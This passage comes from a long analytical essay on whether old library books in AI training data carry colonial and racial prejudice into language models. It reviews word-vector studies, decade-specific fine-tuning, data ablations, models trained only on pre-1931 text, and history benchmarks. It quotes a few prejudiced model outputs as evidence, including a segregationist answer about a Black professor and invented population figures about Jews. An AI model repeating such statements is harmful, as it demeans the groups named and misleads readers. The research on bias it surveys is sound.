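For a company with three times as many old books as Harvard released, the figures in the last row would rise to 2.0% and 7.5%. Google presumably has at least that many, since Harvard was one of its many partner libraries. To get old books above a tenth of a training set as large as Qwen3's, a developer would still need an enormous collection or would have to choose to repeat the books it had.

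Developers do choose how heavily to weight each source. Wikipedia was under 0.2% of the text DeepMind had collected for Gopher, but Rae and colleagues gave it 2% of the training because they wanted the model to train on all of it at least once. They cut news from 29% of the collection to 10% of the training, and kept books at about the same share in both. The weight w is therefore a choice, and developers keep it secret for current commercial models.

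### Whether a small share matters

Old books can make up a much larger share of the text on a thinly documented subject than of the whole training set. The same formula gives the share for one subject, such as a town, if B and R count only text about it. Suppose that old books contain 20,000 tokens about the town and all other sources contain 60,000, which are invented numbers but not absurd for a small place. Old books then supply 25% of the training text about the town if the model trains on them once, and 57% if it trains on them four times. Both could happen even if old books make up less than 3% of all the model's training text.

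Repetition in the training data therefore matters more than it seems. A developer might repeat a library collection because the prose is well edited or because long texts are useful for training, without thinking about Africa. This would unintentionally multiply the weight of colonial authors on subjects that few other texts cover.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect, though. Old books about Africa often cover the same few journeys and wars. If Google found that public-domain books alone gave worse results, its engineers had a reason to favour newer ones. Modern sources on a small town may also repeat the old accounts, in which case removing the original books would change less than the formula suggests.

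The way language models work may also limit the harm from old books. Models predict the next words partly from the style of a passage, so a sentence written like an 1890s travel book makes more of the same likely, while a question in today's English makes a modern answer likely. A model could therefore have learned a great deal of colonial prose and seldom produce it unprompted. This separation should work well for tone and obvious slurs but less well for facts and emphasis, such as which ruler an answer mentions or whose account of a battle it follows, because a model can restate those in modern language.

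## Experiments that change the period of the text and compare the results

Developers keep their mix of old and new books secret, but researchers can still find out whether a text's date matters by applying the same method to texts from different periods and comparing the results. If nothing else changes, any difference must come from the texts or from chance.

Most of this research uses word vectors, which are much simpler than language models. Both learn from which words appear near each other, so a language model could also learn a pattern found in the vectors.

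### Word vectors and association scores

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 100 or more, that represents a word. A program goes through a corpus and adjusts the numbers until words that appear near similar words have similar lists. The numbers are coordinates, so each word is a point in a space with many dimensions.

Cosine similarity measures how near two words are by the angle between their vectors, u and v:

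cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. For example, the two-dimensional vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. According to Stanford News, earlier research found that "honorable" was closer to "man" than to "woman".

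An association score compares a word w with two sets of terms, A and B:

score(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

Here is an example with invented numbers. In books from the 1890s, "Zulu" has a similarity of 0.60 with "warrior", 0.40 with "savage", 0.20 with "farmer" and 0.10 with "teacher". The first pair averages 0.50 and the second 0.15, so the score is the difference, +0.35. In books from the 1990s, the similarities are 0.40 and 0.10 for the first pair and 0.30 and 0.20 for the second. Both pairs average 0.25, so the score is 0.

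A score of 0 can mean that a word is equally close to both sets of terms or that it has little to do with either. The result also depends heavily on which terms the researcher puts in the sets. Usage can change without a change in attitude. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study of *New York Times* articles in which "social" moved away from "equality" between 1855 and 1955 because "social equality" was going out of use as a euphemism in writing about racial segregation.

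### Two centuries of English-language books

In *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022) used word vectors that other researchers had trained on about 850 billion words of Google Books, with a separate set for each decade from 1800 to 1999. They ranked some 600 character traits by how much closer each was to one social group than to a comparison group, instead of choosing two opposed sets of terms. Over the whole period, the groups associated with the most negative traits were the poor, Black people, Hispanic people and the Irish, in that order. For the racial groups, the negative traits were mostly about character, such as "cruel" or "deceitful".

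At least half of a group's top traits changed from one decade to the next, but the average positivity or negativity of those traits mostly stayed the same. If books from the 1980s were about as negative about Black people as books from the 1880s, only in different words, then leaving out the older books would remove more dated vocabulary than negativity.

The finding is limited as evidence about Africa because the category "Black" does not separate Africans from African Americans and, as the researchers acknowledge, the books are Western-centred. Pechenick and colleagues found that academic writing makes up a growing share of Google Books, which could also distort comparisons between decades. However, Charlesworth and colleagues got similar results from a smaller American corpus with a balanced mix of genres.

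In *A Novel Method for Analysing Racial Bias*, Kocyigit, Andy and Wijaya (2023) searched for people's names rather than group labels, because a writer who avoids generalising about a group may still show prejudice when describing one of its members. They collected the names of about 22,000 people connected with the United States and found about 3,000 of them in Google's counts of five-word phrases from American books. Between 1850 and 2000, African Americans' names became relatively more common, but the words around them remained more toxic than those around white Americans' names.

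The same method might work for African rulers, clergy and writers if enough books name them. But it gives very little context, because a two-word name leaves only three other words in a five-word phrase.

### A colonial newspaper, 1816 to 1882

Su, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to colonial writing in *A Dual-View Analysis of Multiple Languages in Colonial Newspapers*. They collected newspapers from Curaçao, Quebec and Havana, but trained word vectors only on the Curaçao paper, *De Curaçaosche Courant*. It was published mostly in Dutch on a Caribbean island where slavery, mainly of Africans and their descendants, was legal until 1863.

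The researchers trained a separate set of word vectors for each year from 1816 to 1882. Each training run produces a space with an arbitrary orientation, so a word's coordinates for 1840 can't be compared directly with those for 1817. To align the spaces, the researchers chose up to 500 "compass" words that they took to be stable in meaning. They then looked for the rotation Q that minimizes ‖CQ − C₁₈₁₇‖, where C holds the compass words' vectors for a given year and C₁₈₁₇ holds those for 1817.

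Their association scores compare a word with terms for property (sale, price, buy, owner) and terms for threat (riot, dangerous, vagrant, steal). The paper lists these terms in English, so the results depend on the Dutch words that stood in for them. The published scores for words for people cover four years. These are the figures for *slaaf*, "slave":

| Year | Similarity to property terms | Similarity to threat terms | Score |
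|---|---|---|---|
| 1817 | 0.42 | 0.07 | +0.35 |
| 1840 | 0.35 | 0.07 | +0.28 |
| 1847 | 0.21 | 0.09 | +0.12 |
| 1870 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

*Arbeider*, "worker", moved the other way, from +0.15 in 1817 to +0.37 in 1870. *Inboorling*, "native", was closest to the threat terms in 1847, at −0.31, and had returned to near zero by 1870. *Vreemdeling*, "stranger", stayed on the threat side throughout, with no statistically significant change. In a separate comparison, the word for labour moved from terms for servitude towards terms for contracts and wages after abolition in 1863.

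Su and colleagues conclude that as slavery declined, the language of property and criminality shifted from enslaved people to workers. The scores fit the claim about property, though "worker" might have moved closer to the property terms "price" and "buy" simply because the newspaper was printing more about wages. The scores don't support the claim about criminality, because "worker" moved away from the threat terms.

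The fall in the score for *slaaf* is also less informative than it looks. Most of it came before 1847, well before abolition. By 1870 the word was close to neither set of terms, but the researchers found very little about slavery in the newspaper after 1863. The 1870 score was probably near zero because the word had become rare, not because the newspaper had begun to write about enslaved people neutrally.

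The 3,249 issues also provide very little text for training word vectors, about 13,000 pages in total, or fewer than 200 a year. Aligning the years does not help, because it rotates each year's vectors without changing the angles between them, and each score uses vectors from only one year. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), which covers earlier work on bias in historical documents, describes small, idiosyncratic corpora and noisy, archaic text as typical difficulties of the field.

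Such pages are hard even for recent language models. When Su and colleagues asked factual questions about images of the Curaçao paper, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.38 out of 1. The older GPT-4o scored 0.74 on short extracts of clean Dutch text.

This is good evidence that the wording of one colonial newspaper changed over time, but weaker evidence about what the change meant. The source is a newspaper rather than a book, it describes people of African descent in the Caribbean rather than people in Africa, and the researchers did not train a language model on it.

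### Seven decades of bestselling novels

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, trained language models on books from different periods. Their corpus, BookPAGE, consists of 593 novels from 1950 to 2019, with 64 to 97 from each decade, chosen mainly from the bestseller lists of the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly*. The novelists are mostly white, male and Christian.

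The researchers started with three existing chat models: Llama 3 70B from Meta, Mixtral 8x7B from the French company Mistral, and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each decade's novels, which produced 21 models. They cut the novels into segments of about 8,000 tokens and trained the models to complete the text.

They then gave each model the start of a sentence, cut off just before a person's race or religion, and collected 50 completions. The five prompts about race described a mass shooting suspect, a surgeon, a mathematician, a stabbing suspect and a student with a perfect score on the SAT, an American college entrance test. The five about religion described someone who defaced a monument, a family with elaborate holiday decorations, volunteers who gave out food, a bookseller who ran free literacy classes and a credit card fraudster. GPT-4 sorted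 the completions into categories, and its categories matched human judgement in 46 of 50 test cases.

Many completions fitted no category. One version of Gemini blamed the mass shooting on Martians.

The main text reports results for Llama 3. The share of its completions that made the mathematician Black fell from 28% with novels from the 1950s to 6% with novels from the 2010s. The share that made the person who defaced the monument a Muslim rose from 22% to 48%, including a rise from 26% to 38% between the 1990s and the 2000s. The researchers attribute this last rise to attitudes after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They describe the trends as consistent across all three models, but their own appendix contradicts this:

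| Completion | Model | 1950s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician is Black | Llama 3 | 28% | 28% | 14% | 6% |
| | Gemini | 20% | 14% | 8% | 34% |
| | Mixtral | 14% | 26% | 2% | 10% |
| Monument defacer is Muslim | Llama 3 | 22% | 26% | 38% | 48% |
| | Gemini | 22% | 20% | 24% | 32% |
| | Mixtral | 38% | 44% | 36% | 42% |
| Fraudster is Muslim | Llama 3 | 0% | 42% | 72% | 40% |
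| | Gemini | 0% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| | Mixtral | 18% | 38% | 54% | 28% |
| Food volunteers are Muslim | Llama 3 | 16% | 10% | 22% | 42% |
| | Gemini | 48% | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| | Mixtral | 18% | 44% | 50% | 50% |

The share of Black mathematicians fell in Llama 3 between the first and last decades but rose in Gemini. In all three models, it dropped between the 1990s and the 2000s. Llama 3's long decline is partly due to fewer mentions of any race, since the share of white mathematicians also fell, from 20% to 10%.

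It is also unlikely that bestsellers of the 1950s contained more Black mathematicians than white ones. A more likely explanation for the completions is that the prompt is worded as if the mathematician's race were worth mentioning, and writers of the time would mostly have mentioned race when the person was not white. If so, the completions reflect writers' habits in mentioning race more than the characters in the novels.

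The results for Islam are mixed too. A rise from 26% to 38% is a difference of six completions out of 50, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The fraud prompt is better evidence of a period effect, because the results for two of the three models peak sharply in the 2000s. But the same two models also came to describe the food volunteers as Muslim more often. Part of the change may therefore come from later novels mentioning Islam more, in good contexts as well as bad.

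### Whether the books caused the differences

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from the books' content and not from the models' design or earlier training. The strongest support for this is that each model had the same starting point for every decade, so differences between its seven versions must come from the novels or from chance.

The researchers also checked that the models had absorbed the novels. After fine-tuning on the 1950s books, between 17% and 23% of the names of people, places and organisations in the models' output matched those books, up from about 1% or less. They also fine-tuned Gemini separately on novels that were in Books3, a collection of pirated books common in training sets, and on novels that were not. The average match was about 21% for the Books3 novels and 22% for the others, so it made little difference whether Gemini might already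 have seen a book.

These checks show that fine-tuning worked, but not where a particular bias came from. To trace a bias to its source, the researchers rely on how similar the three models were after fine-tuning. For instance, all three made the nurse a woman 69% to 73% of the time, but models that learned from similar web text could already have shared that assumption. The models differed more on religion. Averaged over the decades, the fraudster was Muslim in 32% of completions from Llama 3 and 31% from Mixtral, but only 2% from Gemini. If the novels were the main cause, the three should have been closer.

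Another doubt is whether the model's answers reflect only the novels. Word vectors trained on the 1950s novels gave no score for "CEO" because the term was not in them. The Llama 3 version trained on the same novels still completed a sentence about a CEO, and the person was a woman 8% of the time. The model's concept of a CEO must have come from its earlier training, though the novels may also have affected the answer.

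BookPAGE gives moderate evidence that the period of a book can affect a model's answers, but little precise information about how. Its oldest novels are from 1950, later than most of the books in the Harvard collection. Its prompts don't mention Africa, and "Black" in a story about a perfect SAT score almost certainly means African American. The researchers acknowledge that the novels are in English and mostly have Western settings.

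The main obstacle to applying the result to chatbots is that the model trained on the novels last, with nothing else mixed in. The same novels would presumably have had far less effect if they had been spread through pretraining. The paper reports more than 7,772 segments for each decade, but this is more likely the total for all seven decades, since the average 1950s novel would otherwise be nearly a million tokens long. Each version would then have trained on roughly 9 million tokens, less than a millionth of the roughly 15 trillion in Llama 3's pretraining.

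### Changing the pretraining data

Ablations of pretraining data avoid this problem, but they are expensive because each comparison requires training a new model. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small by current standards. They varied the age of the training data for some models and left out one source at a time for others.

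Researchers tested the effect of data age by pretraining four models on web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned the models on news, Twitter and science tasks from particular years and tested them on other years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining data and the test data. The 2022 model did worse than earlier ones on material from the Obama years, so newer data was not always better.

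Fine-tuning on text from the right period did not close the gap. This matters for old books because the date of the pretraining text can have effects that later training does not remove. The effect was also clearer in the 1.5-billion-parameter models than in much smaller ones, so it may be larger still in today's chatbots. But the tasks tested knowledge and classification, not attitudes to peoples. The data sets also differed by when pages were collected, not when the text was written, so a page collected in 2013 could contain a book from 1890.

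Longpre and colleagues used the Pile to test the effect of different sources. Removing its books, about 7% of the text, lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%. Only removing Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, lowered it more. Removing the books also reduced the models' tendency to write toxic text by 6.2%, more than removing any other source.

The second figure is only weak support for the case against books. It appears to be an average of the relative changes on three tests, and about two-thirds of it comes from a single test that uses prompts about gender, race and religion. On that test, the share of toxic completions fell from 4.6% to 4.0%, with margins of error of 0.7 and 0.8 points, so there may have been no real change.

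As with Gopher's training text, toxicity scores are a poor measure of colonial attitudes. The team attributed the books' high scores to strong language and erotic subjects. The Pile's books are also mostly modern, and only a small part are old Project Gutenberg titles. Removing all the books at once cannot separate the effect of a Victorian travel book from that of a recent thriller.

A more useful ablation for Africa would replace only the old books with the same amount of modern text, then compare the resulting model with the original on African places and people that few other sources cover. Repeating it with old books at 1%, 3% and 10% of the mix would show how quickly their influence fades as the share of modern text grows. The test questions would need care, because a model trained on more old text may do worse simply because its training data contains less about the present.

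Training from scratch on old text alone avoids dilution by modern text, but it makes bias harder to test. *Wieszcz-XIX* points out that standard bias tests use today's stereotypes in today's language, so they do not suit a model that writes only pre-1918 Polish.

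## What models trained only on old text say

Several teams have built vintage models since 2025, mostly as tools for historians or to test whether a model can predict events after its cutoff date. None set out to study Africa, but their models are the clearest demonstration so far that a language model can learn a period's attitudes from its printed text.

### Building a model of 1913

*A Language Model from 1913* describes the process in the most detail. Its model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from the Harvard collection. Most of the rest comes from the British Library's books, along with small amounts of parliamentary debate, scientific papers and London court records.

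The team kept only Harvard volumes with high OCR scores and dropped very short paragraphs. They then removed traces of later handling, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes and web addresses. They built the model's token vocabulary from the old text so that it would contain no modern words. They pretrained the model on about two and a half passes through the whole corpus.

Post-training was harder, because the usual examples of a helpful assistant come from living people or modern models. The team instead built each answer from a passage in a period document. An answer could contain only words from its passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", and a program rejected any answer that broke this rule. Anthropic's Claude wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The team then trained a copy of the 1913 model to write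 questions, which produced 287,860 question-and-answer pairs. They also made a small set of example conversations. In 15 of these, the assistant's lines are verbatim speeches from British parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864.

The team calls the corpus "US- and UK-centric" and says it does not represent other English-speaking regions. The model could therefore learn little from the newspapers and pamphlets in which, according to Harris, most African authors of the time published.

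### talkie, Ranke-4B and TimeCapsule

| Model | Parameters | Period of the text | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | 13 billion | Before 1931 | 260 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Up to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 80 billion tokens |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 1800–1875 | 16 billion words |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | 0.35 billion | 1800–1918 | 3.1 billion words |

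The largest of these models is talkie. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, say they ended its training text at the close of 1930 because that was the limit of the American public domain. They used English-language newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions as well as books. For post-training, they took examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Claude then graded talkie's practice answers on how well they followed instructions. The developers acknowledge that using a modern grader makes the model somewhat modern. After this stage, an earlier, smaller version answered in the list format of web articles.

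They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web pages instead of old text. No other vintage model in the table has such a close modern counterpart.

Ranke-4B is a family of models from the University of Zurich. In Göttlich, Loibner and Voth's *History LLMs*, its developers say they want to reconstruct how people reasoned before they knew what came next. The programming news site daily.dev lists the five cutoff dates for the models' training text. A researcher could ask the 1913 and 1946 models the same question about the Belgian Congo, but *History LLMs* contains no sample answers on any subject.

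*TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) covers the earliest period, using 136,302 documents from the Internet Archive, mainly British. Parliamentary and legal papers make up 37% of them, while travel and geography make up only 2%. The text ends in 1875, before the European partition of Africa, so its content about the continent must come largely from explorers, missionaries, traders and the debate over slavery.

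Grigorian and Yaghoobian counted place names to show the corpus's imperial outlook. India ranks fourth, after London, England and France, and Egypt is the only African country in the top ten. They note that distant territories appear mostly as objects of administration, trade, missionary work or military concern. But the counts look wrong. London's 148,223 mentions come to about one per document, which seems low for documents averaging nearly 118,000 words, and the percentages for the ten places add up to 161%. The ranking may still be roughly right if the counts come from a sample.

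### How firmly the cutoff holds

A vintage model is good evidence about old text only if modern text has stayed out of it. One check is to measure how much a passage surprises the model, in bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂ P(passage) / number of bytes in the passage

P is the probability that the model assigns to the passage. If a 100-byte sentence has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, its surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. TypewriterLM averages 1.24 on descriptions of events before its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports a larger gap for its Polish model, whose surprise is about 3 bits per byte higher on words that arose after 1918 than on period words. Two modern Polish models show no such gap.

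Some modern text still gets into the training data. An early version of TypewriterLM, which was supposed to have no knowledge of anything after 1913, generated text saying that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation. The team traced this to the journal of the US House of Representatives, which the catalogue dates to 1789, the year the series began. talkie also generates text about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations.

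The TypewriterLM team warns that leaked modern social values are harder to detect than leaked facts. On race, such leaks would mostly make a model's answers more modern, so they are unlikely to explain a prejudiced answer. The models may also show less prejudice than their sources because of these leaks.

Vintage models are also poor at recalling facts. The TypewriterLM team asked several of them about events from Wikipedia's timelines and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and added something true. On events before each model's cutoff, talkie was correct 34.5% of the time, TypewriterLM at best 6.2%, and TimeCapsule never. Some of the failure comes from lack of practice answering questions, since talkie scored only 2.9% before post-training. But models that cannot date well-known events are a weak test of whether models learn false history of, say, the Asante kingdom from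 old books, and are more informative about tone and attitude.

### "Progress" and "dominion"

Grigorian and Yaghoobian compared where 50 words about civilisation and empire sit in TimeCapsule and in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. In TimeCapsule, "progress" sits near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while in BERT it sits near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". They read the TimeCapsule grouping as the logic of the British Empire's "civilising mission", which treated conquest as advancement.

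This interpretation fits what historians know of Victorian writing, but the comparison is loose. The result is a map made with t-SNE, a method that reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. It tends to keep close neighbours together but distorts longer distances, and there is no significance test. The researchers also chose the 50 words with empire in mind.

The two models were trained on different kinds of writing as well as text from different periods. TimeCapsule learned heavily from parliamentary papers, and Parliament spent much of the century discussing the empire. BERT learned from Wikipedia and self-published novels, which are less likely to mention dominion. A model trained on modern parliamentary debates might also put "progress" near words for government. talkie's twin would be a better comparison for talkie than BERT is for TimeCapsule, although talkie and its twin also learned from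 different kinds of writing.

The paper also reports that "time" leans 2.1 times as far towards "factory" in TimeCapsule as in BERT. The scores appear to be raw projections, which depend on the length of each model's vectors, so a ratio between two models has no clear meaning.

### Prejudice with and without prompting

The most quoted example of prejudice from a vintage model comes from the chatbot talkie. Polay, Farr and Jack's *The Archive is Not a Toy* describes a test in which talkie was asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Its answer was that it would not, because the association would harm the child, and that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. Its output also included the claim that women are intellectually inferior to men.

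This is a single answer to a question that brings up race, so it doesn't show how often talkie would say such a thing. It also sounds like American writing in defence of segregation, and may have little to do with how the model describes Africans. It does show that an attitude can survive post-training. Claude had graded talkie's answers by then, but only on whether they followed instructions. Nothing in the process therefore discouraged segregationist views, whereas developers of commercial chatbots do discourage them.

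*Wieszcz-XIX* comes closer to measuring how often a model produces prejudiced text. Its author gave the largest Polish model 2,577 neutral openings, taken from period documents, that mention no national, ethnic or religious group. The model named such a group in 320 of its continuations. The author read 32 of these by hand and judged three to be prejudiced. If those 32 are typical, about 30 of the 2,577 continuations, or a little over 1%, contain prejudice. Because the sample was so small, the true figure could be under 0.5% or as high as 3%. Automated grading could not replace reading by hand, because when five modern language models applied the same written criterion, the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest.

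A model trained only on print from before 1919 rarely produces open prejudice when the prompt is neutral, but this changes when the prompt names a group. A middle-sized version produced the hostile tavern-keeper described earlier in response to a phrase about Jews in Galicia. Given the same phrase, the largest version wrote in the style of a demographic study, with invented figures. It put the number of foreign Jews at 700,000 and, three lines away, the number in the whole province at 82,000. The tavern-keeper is easy to recognise as a slur, but a reader could mistake the false statistics for information.

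Prompts that name a group are the closer match for questions people ask a chatbot about Africans, which also name them. Neutral openings are a better guide to stories and other writing in which Africans appear without being mentioned in the prompt.

Old books from outside the West can cause the same problem. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a vintage model of Classical Chinese, warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on ethnicity, gender and social rank. A model trained on old text from any society with a strong hierarchy is likely to reproduce that hierarchy. Western libraries pose a further problem for the representation of Africa, because so many of their authors wrote about the continent as outsiders.

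### What they have said about Africa

The published accounts of these models contain almost nothing about Africa and no systematic test of how the models represent it. The TypewriterLM team checked 2,344 historical events but did not break down the results by region, and most of the nine words whose meanings they examined relate to transport. Grigorian and Yaghoobian say that TimeCapsule's imperial associations also appear in the text it writes, but the passages they print are about an English country parish and modern inventions. Levine and colleagues give examples about American politics and computer code.

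A press report in The Decoder, *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, offers a faint hint that talkie's answers leave out Africa. The model's description of 2026 includes European railways, steamships between London and New York, and winters in Paris. Its answer to a question about another world war lists China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. Italy's next major war was its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935. But this is one answer, and plenty of European diplomats in 1930 would have given the same list.

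The claim that vintage models reproduce colonial views of Africans is therefore an inference. The models reproduce prejudice against Jews and Black people, and their sources include a great deal of colonial writing, so it would be surprising if Africans were an exception. But nobody has established which stereotypes of Africans the models learned, how strongly, or about which peoples.

### Chronologic

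If a vintage model describes an African kingdom in hostile terms, the next question is whether writers of the time really wrote that way. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of how accurately models represent the past. It has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, and the correct answers nearly always come word for word from those texts. Some questions ask for facts or a missing sentence, and others ask for a short passage written as a particular kind of person would have written it.

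In one question, the model must say how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, answering as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had led the way, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay. Both passages are authentic writing from the period, so a model that has learned only the dominant colonial view will fail.

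Underwood and colleagues deliberately added neglected perspectives, including the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in Bombay, Madras, Peking and Tokyo. They credit these books to the Harvard collection, so the TypewriterLM team slightly overstates the problem when it says that other regions are absent. Underwood and colleagues mention no book published in Africa. Samuel Johnson's *The History of the Yorubas*, from 1921, would suit the format well, with a British official's account of the same events as the wrong answer.

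The test has two forms of scoring. For open models, the researchers can compare the probability that a model assigns to the real answer with the probabilities it assigns to the wrong ones. These are the percentages of questions on which the real answer came out on top:

| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before post-training | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
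| talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, a modern model | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| The same Qwen model, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

talkie beats its twin in every column, which is good evidence that the period of the training text matters even when two models share a design. But it still preferred a wrong answer on most questions. The Qwen results suggest that fine-tuning on old text changes a model's style much more than its knowledge, since the score for filling in text quadrupled while the score for knowledge fell slightly.

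In the other form of scoring, models write their own answers. A modern model then compares the harder ones, two at a time, with real and wrong answers. A Bradley–Terry model, similar to the rating system in chess, turns the wins and losses into a strength θ for each answer, such that

P(answer i beats answer j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 on writing in context and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, compared with 32.9 for talkie's chat version. Genuine period answers average 90 on this scale. The scale is rough. When six people judged 90 pairs of answers, two readers of the same pair agreed only 67% of the time, and readers agreed with the automated ranking about as often.

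talkie's low score here has more to do with its limited ability than with its sources, because it struggles to follow the more complicated questions. The commercial models fail differently, by exaggerating. They put "thee" and "thou" into the mouths of characters who would not have used them, and make women implausibly pious. A student who asks a chatbot to speak as a colonial officer may similarly get a caricature.

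### Whether to clean a vintage model

Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue for leaving the prejudice in these models. Scholars want to study how Victorians justified empire, and a model trained to avoid imperial language is no use for that. They write that fixing the bias "would be to falsify the historical record". They accept that public assistants need safety training and limit their argument to specialised models for scholars and artists.

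Polay and colleagues, writing about talkie, reject the idea that there is an untouched record to protect. talkie's developers had described adding guardrails as putting a thumb on the scale, and the critics answer that the choice of texts had already biased the model. Duvenaud, one of the developers, said on a podcast that 1930 was the latest date with "almost zero legal headaches". Farr, one of the critics, met the other two developers five months before the release and asked what the corpus would include and leave out. The critics say the developers showed only vague interest.

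The critics are right on this point, and the developers of vintage models partly agree with them. Grigorian and Yaghoobian acknowledge that their sources come mostly from the centre of the British Empire and underrepresent colonised people and oral traditions. Göttlich and colleagues report that Ahmad, a participant at their workshop, warned that such models are never neutral and may reproduce colonial hierarchies. Every team has also altered its material, if only by discarding badly scanned pages.

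The case for preserving old texts still holds despite the critics' point. Adding a Lagos newspaper to a corpus could not falsify the record the way deleting a racist pamphlet could. Grigorian and Yaghoobian themselves suggest adding colonial newspapers and texts from outside Britain, and talkie's developers say they want more languages. But Polay and colleagues admit that the multilingual and ephemeral sources needed for a fuller archive do not exist in machine-readable form. Selecting better from what libraries have scanned would help, but it could not produce a balanced account of nineteenth-century Africa.

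They also disagree about how to present such answers to the public. talkie's website now hides flagged answers behind a button that reads "Show it anyway". Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the answer reflects a narrow and incomplete view of the past, since a casual user could mistake the prejudice of an educated elite for what everyone believed. *Wieszcz-XIX* opposes suppressing such text in a research model but recommends against any public chatbot without a filter and a clear explanation. This position seems the most sensible, because researchers need the raw output and can read the documentation, while most website visitors won't read it.

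In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people guess how either talkie or GPT-5.5 would judge various moral situations. Those who were assigned talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today, so encountering period attitudes can correct an idealized view of history. The experiment doesn't settle whether users will take one group's view for everyone's, as critics worry. Yakura and colleagues also caution that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the time believed.

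### What follows for ordinary chatbots

Vintage models are strong evidence that pretraining on old books can teach a model prejudice. But like the models fine-tuned on BookPAGE, they cannot show how much of that prejudice remains after training on modern text and safety training.

*Chronologic* offers some evidence that general-purpose commercial models have learned what the prose of particular decades sounds like. When GPT-6 Astra imitates an author of 1884, a program trained to date prose usually places the result within four years of that date. These models can therefore probably write in a colonial voice, but they depend heavily on being told whose voice to use. GPT-5.4's score for writing in context fell from 68 to 54 when the questions were paired with the wrong historical settings. This supports the idea that questions in today's English will mostly get answers in a modern voice.

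It is less clear that they learned the voice from library books. Underwood and colleagues took 60 passages from 16 little-known books in their set, removed a name from each, and asked four modern models to supply it. The models got none right in 240 attempts. They may never have trained on these books, or they may have trained on them without memorising the names, as is usual with text a model sees only once or twice. Running the same test on talkie, whose training data included books from the Harvard collection, would help show which explanation is right.

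Commercial models exaggerate period writing in much the same way that modern historical novels and films overdo the manners of the past. A chatbot that sounds Victorian about Africa could have learned this from recent imitations, so a colonial tone does not prove that the model learned from colonial books.

talkie and its twin would allow a direct test at little cost, since both models already exist. A researcher could give each the same few hundred openings about African peoples and places and have readers from those places judge the results without knowing which model wrote them. The difference would give a rough idea of the most that old text could do in a model of this size. If talkie turned out only slightly worse than the twin on a given subject, old books could hardly be the main cause of a modern chatbot's failures there. A large difference would justify the greater expense of training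 further models on mixtures of old and new text.

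## Tests of what deployed models know about African history, places and literature

Researchers can test what a chatbot knows about Africa without knowing what its developer trained it on, but the results can be hard to interpret. A model may do badly on a subject because its training text contained little about it, or because most of that text was in a language the model handles poorly. The questions may also come from Western scholarship, so that a model scores better by agreeing with it. And a model can have plenty of information about a place or a writer and still never mention them.

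Most of the models in these tests date from 2022 to 2025, and companies have since replaced many of them, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Past societies on the Niger and the Ghanaian coast

The broadest test of historical knowledge uses Seshat, a database in which research assistants and academic experts record what scholars know about past societies. In 2024, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned 36,000 of its entries into multiple-choice questions for *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. The entries cover some 600 societies, mostly from before 1850. Each question asks whether a society had some feature, such as writing, in a given period. The possible answers are "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent", where "inferred" means scholars have only indirect evidence.

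A model that always answered "present" would get 47% of the questions right, because that is the most common answer. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ¼ × (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)

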